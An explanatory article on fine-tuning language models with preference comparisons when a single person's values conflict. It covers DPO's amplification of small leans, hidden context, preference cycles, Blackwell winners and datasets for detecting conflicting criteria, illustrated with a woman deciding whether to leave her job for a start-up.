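# Fine-tuning a language model when one person's values conflict: methods that use paired preference data

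## What does it mean for one person's values to conflict in preference data?

Developers commonly adapt a language model to its users by fine-tuning it on preference data. Someone reads two responses to the same request and chooses the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the one chosen. This works best when the choices are consistent. Different people often choose differently, but one person's choices can also conflict, because a person can hold values that favour different answers to the same question.

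Suppose a woman with a salaried job asks a chatbot whether she should leave it for a start-up. She values security, which her steady income provides, and achievement, which she could pursue at the start-up by building a product and leading a team. One good response advises her to stay because young companies can run out of money, and suggests that she ask her employer for a bigger role. Another good response advises her to go because she has savings, few obligations and an offer that may not come again. She could endorse either. If she is asked to mark the better response, she will choose one, and the data will record that choice but not the value that favored the other.

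### Values, preferences and conflict

Security and achievement are two of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that hold across situations, serve as standards for judging actions, and have an order of importance that characterises each person. He arranges the ten in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Security is opposite self-direction and stimulation, while achievement is opposite universalism and benevolence. Security and achievement are therefore not opposites, and a single act can serve both, such as accepting a promotion at her present employer. They conflict here because of the start-up's offer. Such a conflict depends on the request and the available answers as well as on the person.

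A stated value is something a person says matters to them, whether in a questionnaire, a profile or a prompt. A preference is narrower, since it ranks one particular option above another. Economists have long known that what people say they prefer can differ from what they choose. Drawing on older work in economics, *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. It attributes the gap to ideals and social desirability, which influence what people say, and to context and trade-offs, which influence what they do. The woman might write in a questionnaire that achievement matters most to her and still mark the cautious answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that preferences are therefore a poor substitute for the values themselves. If this is right,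 anyone who uses the answer she marked to learn her values has to infer them, and may infer them wrongly.

Within-person conflict, then, means that two values of the same person favour different responses to the same request. It differs from indifference, though both can leave a person unable to choose. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal version of the difference. In its simplest form, each value $j$ has a weight $\omega_j$ and favours response A over response B with strength $\delta_j$, which is negative if the value favours B. They add up the evidence for each response separately:

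$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\delta_j, 0).$$

The sum $s^+ + s^-$ measures how much is at stake, and the difference $s^+ - s^-$ measures how clearly the evidence favours one side. A person is indifferent when the sum falls below some threshold. She is in conflict when the sum is large enough but the difference is small relative to it. If security and achievement each have a weight of one half, and security favours staying with strength 0.8 while achievement favours leaving with strength 0.7, the evidence is 0.40 for staying and 0.35 for leaving. The sum is 0.75 and the difference is only 0.05, so she is in conflict. If she were choosing a font for her resignation letter, the sum and the difference would both be close to zero, and she would be indifferent. Flanigan and Si illustrate conflict with a runaway trolley that will hit either one's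 mother or a thousand strangers, and indifference with one that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

Some conflicts are harder to describe as a clash between two named values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes people as having several layers of preference at once. In its example, someone works to support a family and finds that the growing demands of the work undermine that commitment. The person's commitment to their family is then a reason both for and against working the extra hours.

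Disagreement between people is a separate problem with a larger literature. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that developers who pool comparisons from many annotators optimise for an "average user" who may match no real person particularly well, and proposes learning each person's preferences separately. That wouldn't resolve the conflicts of the woman with the job offer, since every conflicting comparison in her data would be her own. According to Flanigan and Si, trade-offs across people require someone to define a fair external rule, whereas the task within one person is to learn how that person wants to make them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, more pessimistically, that a reward function may fail to capture even one person's values.

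### How common such requests are

Questions like hers are ordinary. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of some 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, and that 26% of those conversations were about work and careers.

The best direct estimate of how often requests for personal advice involve a value conflict comes from Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They sampled 10,000 English-language opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify the requests for personal advice and score each of 19 values (a refinement of Schwartz's ten) as absent, somewhat relevant or central. They counted a value tension whenever at least two central values came from different quarters of Schwartz's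 circle. In the sample, 92 were requests for advice, and 23 of those contained a tension (25%, 95% confidence interval 17.3% to 34.7%).

The figure is based on 23 requests and one model's labels. The counting rule is also looser than the definition of within-person conflict, because two values from different quarters can both be central to a request and still favour the same answer. But the count omits tensions that emerge later in a conversation or in requests for something other than advice, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh call it conservative. If a quarter of the guidance conversations in Anthropic's sample also contained a tension, that would be roughly 9,400 conversations, or 1.5% of the full sample. Such tensions are probably rare in chatbot use overall but common when people ask for advice.

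### Fine-tuning, comparisons and the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset, after the model has learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example responses, and training lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which raises the probability of each example. The model learns to imitate these examples, so in the woman's case, whoever writes "stay" or "go" into the example has already made the choice.

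Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so experiments in this area often train an adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021) describes the usual kind, low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only pairs of small matrices. The product of each pair acts as a correction to a layer's weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of almost 17 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. Because adapters are small, keeping several variants of one model takes little extra storage; Poole and Jahanbakhsh, for instance, train one adapter for each value.

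Preference training starts from comparisons. A comparison is a record $(x, y_w, y_l)$ that holds a prompt, the response the person preferred ($w$ for "winning") and the response she rejected ($l$ for "losing"). To learn from such records, one needs an assumption about how people's marks come about, and the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x, y)$, a number saying how good it is, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

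$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Because each response gets a single number, the job offer and the choice of font look alike, with nearly equal rewards and a predicted choice close to a coin flip. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and related models are the special case of their framework in which conflict and indifference make no difference to behaviour. These models use only the difference between $s^+$ and $s^-$, and they treat any indecision as noise.

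The older way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate model that predicts the reward, then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model that best meets this goal has a known form,

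$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that Bradley–Terry needs. What remains contains only probabilities that the language model can compute. For the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, this remainder is called the implicit reward:

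$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Maximising the likelihood of the recorded comparisons then means minimising the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons in the data, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a copy of the model saved after SFT. The implicit reward is positive when training has made a response more likely than it was at the start. Every update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the model currently ranks the two. The weight is one half before training, when both implicit rewards are zero. It falls towards zero as the model comes to rank the pair as the person did, and rises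 towards one if the model ranks them the other way round.

The number $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from the reference model to express a preference. For a 73% preference, the odds between the two responses must differ from the reference model's odds by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The factor builds up over the whole response, so even the larger one comes to only about 5% per token over 200 tokens.

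### Two kinds of pair

Papers on this subject use the word "paired" for two different kinds of record. One is the comparison, with its chosen and rejected responses. The other is a two-sided example, in which the same scenario has two answers, each written to suit one of two opposing values. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, train on two-sided examples, which they write as

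$$(x, p^+, y^+), \quad (x, p^-, y^-).$$

The scenario $x$ is the same in both halves, $p^+$ and $p^-$ are descriptions of the opposing values, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the matching answers. One of their oppositions, risk-taking against risk-averse, comes close to the woman's dilemma: in their definition, risk-averse people put safety and stability first and may miss out on growth. The loss is a weighted sum of two SFT losses,

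$$-\lambda_+ \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p^+) \;-\; \lambda_- \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p^-),$$

where $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ set how much each side counts. It has no term for a rejected response. Training raises the probability of "stay" when the input describes a cautious person and of "go" when the input describes a bold one.

The same two texts can make either kind of record. With their value descriptions attached, "stay" and "go" form a two-sided example. Without the descriptions, they form a comparison that favours security if "stay" is marked as chosen and achievement if "go" is. An ordinary comparison doesn't record which value led to the choice, so if the woman's data held both versions, they would contradict each other. Methods for handling conflict start from one kind of record or the other, and a result obtained with two-sided examples may not carry over to comparisons.

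### What it would mean to resolve a conflict

Wang and colleagues describe their method as resolving conflicting values, meaning that one model can serve either side on request. It gives the cautious answer to a user who appears cautious and the bold answer to a user who appears bold. This is useful to someone who knows which side she wants to hear from, but the woman with the job offer doesn't know, and a good case for each side doesn't resolve her conflict.

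Resolving the conflict can also mean finding how much security she would give up for how much achievement. A method of this kind estimates trade-off weights, like the $\omega_j$ in Flanigan and Si's model, and favours the response with the higher weighted total. This assumes that she has a settled trade-off. Flanigan and Si compute the weighted total as a convenient measure, but they do not claim that the person most prefers the option with the highest total. Their caution makes sense when the two sides are as close as 0.40 and 0.35.

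A third possibility is an answer that serves both values. She might ask her employer for six months' unpaid leave, or work for the start-up at weekends until her savings would cover a year without pay. Schwartz observes that people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, and a plan that runs over several months allows for this. Such an answer may not exist in her circumstances, for example if the start-up wants a full-time commitment by Friday.

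Success in one of these senses is little evidence of success in the others. A model could score perfectly on a test of switching sides when a user asks, yet have no information about how this woman weighs her salary against the chance to build something.

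## Why does ordinary preference training fail to settle such a conflict?

Suppose the woman with the job offer compares the same two answers, "stay" and "go", on several occasions and doesn't always choose the same one. DPO has to fit these contradictory comparisons with a single difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. That difference depends on how often she chose each answer, whatever her reasons were.

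### Cancellation and amplification

Let $q$ be the share of her comparisons that favour "stay" (A) over "go" (B), and let $m = \hat r_\theta(x, A) - \hat r_\theta(x, B)$ be the margin between the two implicit rewards. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$L(m) = -q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-m).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = q$. That happens at $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of $q$, also written $\text{logit}(q)$. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version: for any pair, the margin that minimises the loss is the log-odds of the preference. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a change in log-probability, so the model's log-ratio of A to B shifts by $\text{logit}(q)/\beta$. In terms of odds,

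$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If her choices split evenly between "stay" and "go", the last factor is 1 and the model keeps the preference it started with. In the first update, the pushes towards the two answers are already equally strong, so they cancel. A model that began nine times as likely to write "stay" as "go" will still be nine times as likely after training, and she could easily mistake its answer for advice based on her own choices.

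A small imbalance, however, can have a very large effect. The table shows how much training multiplies the odds of "stay" over "go". It also shows the resulting chance of "stay", assuming the model started with even odds and writes one of the two.

| Share favouring "stay" | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 | Chance of "stay" at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 55% | 1.2 | 7.4 | 88% |
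| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 98% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4,800 | 99.98% |

If the model starts out equally likely to write either answer and $\beta = 1$, it would write "stay" exactly as often as she chose it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 70% preference becomes near certainty, because the odds are multiplied by $(7/3)^{10}$. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one of their experiments, and at 0.05 the same preference would multiply the odds by about 23 million. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces a bias of this kind to the KL penalty and calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

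Whether the amplification is a fault depends on why she chose "go" 30% of the time, and the DPO loss is the same whatever the reason. If those choices were slips, she would probably want the model to ignore them, and DPO does roughly the right thing. But if she chose "go" when achievement mattered more to her, training has almost erased one of her values.

The calculation assumes that the model can fit each pair freely and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. In practice, a network uses the same weights for every prompt, and training normally stops earlier. The calculation also describes only the ratio between two complete responses. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. A higher ratio also does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes the more likely one. If the starting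 model was 10,000 times as likely to write "go" as "stay", a 4,800-fold shift towards "stay" would still leave "go" about twice as likely.

Real data also rarely contain enough repeated comparisons to measure $q$. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% in a small sample, which happens about half the time with three comparisons. The best margin is then infinite, and the ideal DPO solution gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever $\beta$ is. If she ranks each pair only once, every pair looks unanimous. Her contradictions are then spread over similar prompts with differently worded answers, and how far they cancel depends on how well the network can tell those prompts apart.

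Identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, replaces the log-odds with a bounded quantity. For two responses compared only with each other, the log-ratio shifts by $(q - \tfrac12)/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 70% lean multiplies the odds by 7.4, compared with 4,800 under DPO, and even if she always prefers the same response, the odds are multiplied by only about 150. IPO therefore amplifies a lean less, but an even split still gives a shift of zero, so it does no more than DPO to settle the conflict when she is evenly torn.

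### Lost context

Her choices may be less contradictory than they look. Suppose she favours security when she is thinking about her family, and chooses "stay" 90% of the time, but favours achievement when she is thinking about her career, and chooses "stay" only 20% of the time. If the prompt makes clear which she has in mind, a model can learn both patterns. But if she types "Should I take the offer?" in both cases, the data doesn't include whether she was thinking about her family or her career, which would explain her choices.

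With equal numbers of each, "stay" wins 55% of the comparisons. If the model starts out equally likely to write either answer, then after training at $\beta = 0.1$ it writes "stay" 88% of the time, even when she is asking about her career. If 60% of the comparisons came from career questions instead, "stay" would win 48% of them and the model would write it only 31% of the time. The advice would change from mostly "stay" to mostly "go" even though her values had not changed. Naming the relevant value in the prompt can restore the distinction, but only if someone knows which value it was.

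In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for such missing information, which includes anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally common, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. The Borda count comes from a voting rule, and in this case one woman's states of mind would correspond to the voters.

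Borda count ignores how much each choice mattered. Suppose her rent is due on one occasion in four, when staying is worth 10 units more to her than going, and on the other three going is worth 1 unit more. Staying is better by 1.75 units on average, yet "go" wins 75% of the comparisons, and DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of "go" over "stay" by about 59,000. More data would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with an unlimited number of them.

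They also measured the effect in a public dataset of conversations, in which raters had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both together, without marking which instruction the raters had followed in the combined data. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people design to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. The helpfulness model gave the harmful answer a higher reward than the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, and the harmlessness model did so on 3.7%. The combined model did so on 25.1%, a result between the two standards that neither group of raters had asked for. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the combined model matched the raters' choices 68.2% of the time, against 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5%, no better than chance, for the harmlessness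 model.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. On the combined data, the response itself explained less of the variation in reward than it did on either half alone (0.53, against 0.89 and 0.77, in one version of the method), which indicated that something was missing from the data. In the other version, ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% of each distribution, cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Pessimism suits jailbreaks because most people would agree that a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one, but there is no such agreement about which mistake is worse in a choice between a salary and a start-up. The dataset also combines ratings that many people made under two sets of instructions, so the results show how the mechanism works but not how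 strongly it affects one person's data.

### Cycles

With three values and three options, even a person who applies the same rule every time can produce comparisons that no reward fits. Add a third answer, "go freelance", and a third value, time with her family. Suppose that her values rank the options as follows:

- **Security:** stay, start-up, freelance.
- **Achievement:** start-up, freelance, stay.
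- **Family time:** freelance, stay, start-up.

If she picks whichever answer two of her three values favour, she prefers staying to the start-up, the start-up to freelancing, and freelancing to staying. A single reward would have to satisfy $r(\text{stay}) > r(\text{start-up}) > r(\text{freelance}) > r(\text{stay})$, which is impossible.

The cycle comes from counting values without regard to strength. If she instead scored each option on each value and added the scores with fixed weights, the totals would be a single reward and her preferences could not form a cycle. People do not always choose this way. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) list merging several objectives into one judgement among the most common causes of cyclic preferences, citing 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky.

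Bradley–Terry imposes a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. Because it predicts every log-odds from a difference between two rewards, the predictions must add up to zero round any three responses:

$$f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1) = 0, \qquad f(y, y') = r(y) - r(y').$$

If she made each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time, the true log-odds would add up to $3 \log 2$, or about 2.08. Preferences with a clear order can also break the condition. If A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, the condition requires A to beat C 88% of the time, so a person who prefers A to C only 73% of the time violates it.

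A bigger model doesn't remove the problem. Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, as the average square of this sum over random triples of responses. As the network grows, the gap between the best achievable loss and the ideal loss shrinks to at most $\mathcal{I}/24$. But if the preference probabilities and the model's predictions all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the gap is always at least $\delta^2 \mathcal{I}/6$.

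What training learns instead depends on how often each pair is compared. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit to the true preferences, measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the woman compares all three pairs equally often, the closest fit gives the three options equal rewards, so her cycle looks like indifference and the model keeps its starting preferences. If she compares the start-up to staying four times as often as she compares either of the other pairs, the closest fit puts staying first, freelancing second and the start-up last. At $\beta = 0.1$, training then multiplies the odds of "stay" over "freelance" by nearly 10, although she chose freelancing over staying two-thirds of the time.

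Such cycles are common among LLM judges, the language models that many developers use in place of human raters, though how often individual people form them when rating chatbot answers is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B compare several responses to each of 100 prompts. One version of the judge saw a full checklist of requirements and gave one overall preference, while another judged each item separately. Both often produced cycles when comparing many responses. Judging the items separately reduced the number of cycles but did not eliminate them, so merging criteria was only part of the cause.

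### Blackwell winners

Game theory offers a way to choose when every option loses to some other option. A von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any alternative. Such a lottery always exists. In the woman's cycle, it gives each answer a probability of one third. Against "stay", it ties if it draws "stay", loses if it draws the start-up and wins if it draws freelancing, so it wins half the time on average, counting a tie as half a win. However, the lottery is based only on her overall choices, which don't show which value favoured which answer.

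Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, argue that using only overall preferences loses something important. In their example, one self-driving policy is comfortable, another is fast, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. A policy that alternates between the two is acceptable on both comfort and speed, and a majority prefers it to either. A calculation based on the overall preferences could not have predicted this, because in such a calculation a mixture's chance of winning is the average of the chances of the policies it combines.

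Their solution keeps the criteria separate. Let $\mathbf{P}(\pi, \pi')$ be the list of probabilities that a lottery $\pi$ beats a rival $\pi'$, with one entry for each criterion. Someone then chooses a target set $S$ of acceptable lists, such as "at least 40% on comfort and at least 40% on speed". The Blackwell winner is the lottery that stays closest to the target against its worst rival:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\pi'}\; \text{dist}\big(\mathbf{P}(\pi, \pi'),\, S\big).$$

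Every fixed weighting of the criteria corresponds to some target set, but Bhatia and colleagues prove that some Blackwell winners cannot be obtained with any weighting.

In the woman's original dilemma, suppose that "stay" always wins on security, "go" always wins on achievement, and the target is 50% on both. The Blackwell winner is a coin flip between them. Against "stay" it scores only 25% on security, since it ties half the time and loses the other half, and against "go" it scores 25% on achievement. No other mixture of the two has a higher minimum score. A third answer, such as unpaid leave, would come closer to the target if it won 40% of the time against "stay" on security and 40% against "go" on achievement. The method can therefore select a compromise, but only if the compromise is already among the options and does nearly as well as each extreme on that extreme's best criterion.

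Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five simulated driving policies. Fifty online participants compared all ten pairs, both overall and on five criteria such as speed, predictability and collision risk. One policy won overall and under each of nine sets of weights, including the average of the participants' own. The researchers had fixed two target sets before collecting the data, and for each they computed the Blackwell winner, which was a mixture of policies. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred one of these mixtures to the overall winner (one-sided p = 0.03), but 71% preferred the overall winner to the other mixture. The hypothesis required only one of the two mixtures to win, so this p-value is modest evidence. The opposite results also show how much the outcome depends on the target set, and the researchers leave open how to choose a good one. They also pooled participants'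 answers, so the study doesn't show that a Blackwell winner suits any particular person.

### The Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner

Searching for the worst rival is feasible with five driving policies but not with a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses. An unrestricted rival might also make every model look bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the rival close to the reference model. They define the value of a model $\pi$ as

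$$V(\pi) = \min_{w}\, \min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big\langle w(x),\, \mathbf{P}(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x)\big\rangle + \tau\, \text{KL}\big(\pi'(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

The weights $w(x)$ are non-negative and add up to one for each prompt. The angle brackets stand for the weighted average of the win probabilities, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on the rival. A Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner is a model with the highest possible $V$. Such a model does as well as possible against nearby rivals on whichever criterion is worst for it.

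The definition involves three choices, but two of them turn out to be easy. With the penalty in place, the best rival has a known formula: it is the reference model with extra probability on responses that $\pi$ seldom beats. Once the formula replaces the rival, the weights that hurt $\pi$ most always put everything on one criterion, so it is enough to check the criteria one by one and take the lowest value. Only the model itself still needs training. The resulting algorithm, PROSPER, repeats four steps:

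1. For each prompt, sample responses from the current model and from the reference model.
2. Have an LLM judge compare them on every criterion, and find the criterion on which the current model does worst.
3. Score each response by how often it beats the reference model's responses on that criterion, with more weight on those that the current model tends to lose to.
4. Adjust the model so that the change in log-probability between two responses matches the difference in their scores, by minimising a squared error.

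Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on real user prompts, each with its own machine-written checklist whose items served as the criteria. They compared PROSPER with RLCF, an earlier method that combines the checklist scores into one reward using weights set by a language model, and with a variant of PROSPER whose judge gives one overall preference. The win rates below, in per cent, are for the 7-billion-parameter models on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-5 mini as the judge.

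| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, one overall preference | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, separate criteria | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER clearly beats RLCF, but separate criteria explain only part of the gain. Compared with the variant that uses one overall preference, they add five points on Arena-Hard and almost nothing on AlpacaEval. On 500 held-out prompts, PROSPER's responses beat the untrained model's about three-quarters of the time and RLCF's about two-thirds of the time, according to the same judge that guided the training. The average over five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7.

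These criteria, such as following the instructions and using a suitable tone, were requirements that a good answer should meet all at once, so it makes sense to improve whichever one the model handles worst. But the woman may be willing to give up a good deal of security for a little achievement, or the reverse, and nothing in $V$ represents that willingness. If she cared ten times as much about security as about achievement, PROSPER would still train on whichever value was doing worse, and would produce the same model as for someone with the opposite priorities. A target set could express her priorities, but she would have to know them well enough to choose it. And where the best solution is a lottery, the model may advise her on Monday to stay and on Tuesday to go, which balances the two values over many conversations but is little help with a decision she makes once.

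## How are conflicts found, and how are they told apart from noise or a change of mind?

Finding the Blackwell winner requires a separate judgement for each value, which ordinary comparisons do not contain. To find out whether the woman's values favour different answers, researchers have to add scores on separate criteria, a named criterion, or a record of what she wanted at other times. Even then, she may have made two opposite choices because of a slip or a change of mind rather than a conflict.

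### Opposite signs on separate criteria

The most direct check is to score both responses on each criterion and subtract one response's scores from the other's. If some differences are positive and others negative, the criteria favour different responses. Here are invented scores from 1 to 5 for the woman's two answers.

| Criterion | "Stay" | "Go" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects her income | 5 | 2 | +3 |
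| Advances her career | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Describes the risks accurately | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Gives clear next steps | 4 | 4 | 0 |

"Stay" has the higher total, 15 against 13, so someone who weighs the criteria equally would prefer it. This is a conflict pair, a comparison in which the preferred response does worse than the rejected one on some criterion, in this case her career.

Two research teams have counted conflicting pairs in public datasets, using different rules. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, count a conflict if any two criteria favour different responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, count a conflict if a criterion and the overall preference favour different responses.

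| Dataset | Criteria | Share in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | helpfulness and harmlessness | 53.8% |
| HelpSteer | three of its five criteria | 11.9% |
| HelpSteer | four of its five criteria | 15.9% |
| HelpSteer | all five: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 17.9% |
| UltraFeedback | helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, against the overall preference | nearly 30% |

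BeaverTails consists of safety-related questions with pairs of answers. Li and colleagues used a subset of 10,000 items, but the files they link to belong to a related dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

By chance, two unrelated criteria would favour different responses half the time. The BeaverTails rate is only slightly higher, which fits two almost unrelated labels better than the strong conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Li and colleagues infer from it. With five unrelated criteria, at least two would disagree about 94% of the time, so HelpSteer's 18% means that its criteria mostly favour the same response. Ties account for some of that gap. If two responses score equally on a criterion, that criterion cannot conflict with the others, so including tied pairs in the count lowers the rate.

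Conflict rates also depend on how researchers pair responses. To build their training data, Zhang, Liu and colleagues paired the response with the highest average rating with a random other response to the same prompt. The highest-rated response will usually win on most criteria, so pairs of similar quality would probably contain more conflicts. The team then labeled each pair using one criterion, and varied how often they used each criterion to create versions of the dataset with 10%, 20% and 30% conflicting labels.

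None of these figures measures within-person conflict. GPT-4 wrote the UltraFeedback ratings, and its scores for honesty and helpfulness do not measure how much any user cares about either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the conflicts they count mainly to poor data quality rather than real trade-offs between the criteria, but this is part of their definition and they do not test it. Opposite signs are best treated as a way to find candidate conflicts. A one-point difference counts as much as a four-point difference, and a conflict between two criteria matters to the woman only if she holds both of the values behind them.

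### Naming the criterion

A stricter check is to name one criterion at a time and see whether the ranking reverses. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for this purpose in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They note that two annotators often agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and suggest that part of the disagreement comes from unstated context. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most preferences between chatbot answers are non-basic. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

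Their Reasonable Preference Reversal data contain over 20,000 items in pairs. Both items in a pair have the same prompt and the same two responses, but a different context, and the preferred response changes with the context. The team made them with GPT-4 Turbo in five steps:

1. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and removed those with an explicitly correct answer, which left 42,000.
2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, so that each response would win under one criterion. The instructions asked for criteria of different kinds and ruled out direct opposites such as "concise" and "detailed".
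3. The model checked each item against five requirements. Among other things, both responses had to be of high quality, and a fair number of reasonable people had to be likely to adopt each criterion. About 32,000 pairs remained.
4. For each criterion, the model wrote a scenario of up to 100 words. The scenario had to imply the criterion without stating it.
5. The model checked the scenarios, and the team dropped both items of a pair if either one failed.

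This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. In one pair, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other the economics of the restaurant trade. The first should be preferred if the user is a student in a nutrition class, and the second if the user is preparing for a business competition.

To check the labels, the researchers themselves judged 100 items with criteria and 100 with scenarios, without seeing which response was meant to be preferred. They agreed with the intended answer on 97% of the items with criteria and 95% of those with scenarios. People who had not designed the dataset might agree less often.

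A model that ignores the context will prefer the same response both times in each pair and be right exactly once, so it cannot do well. The table shows the percentage of test items on which several models of the time chose the intended response.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| The same model after training on the reversal data | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
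| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

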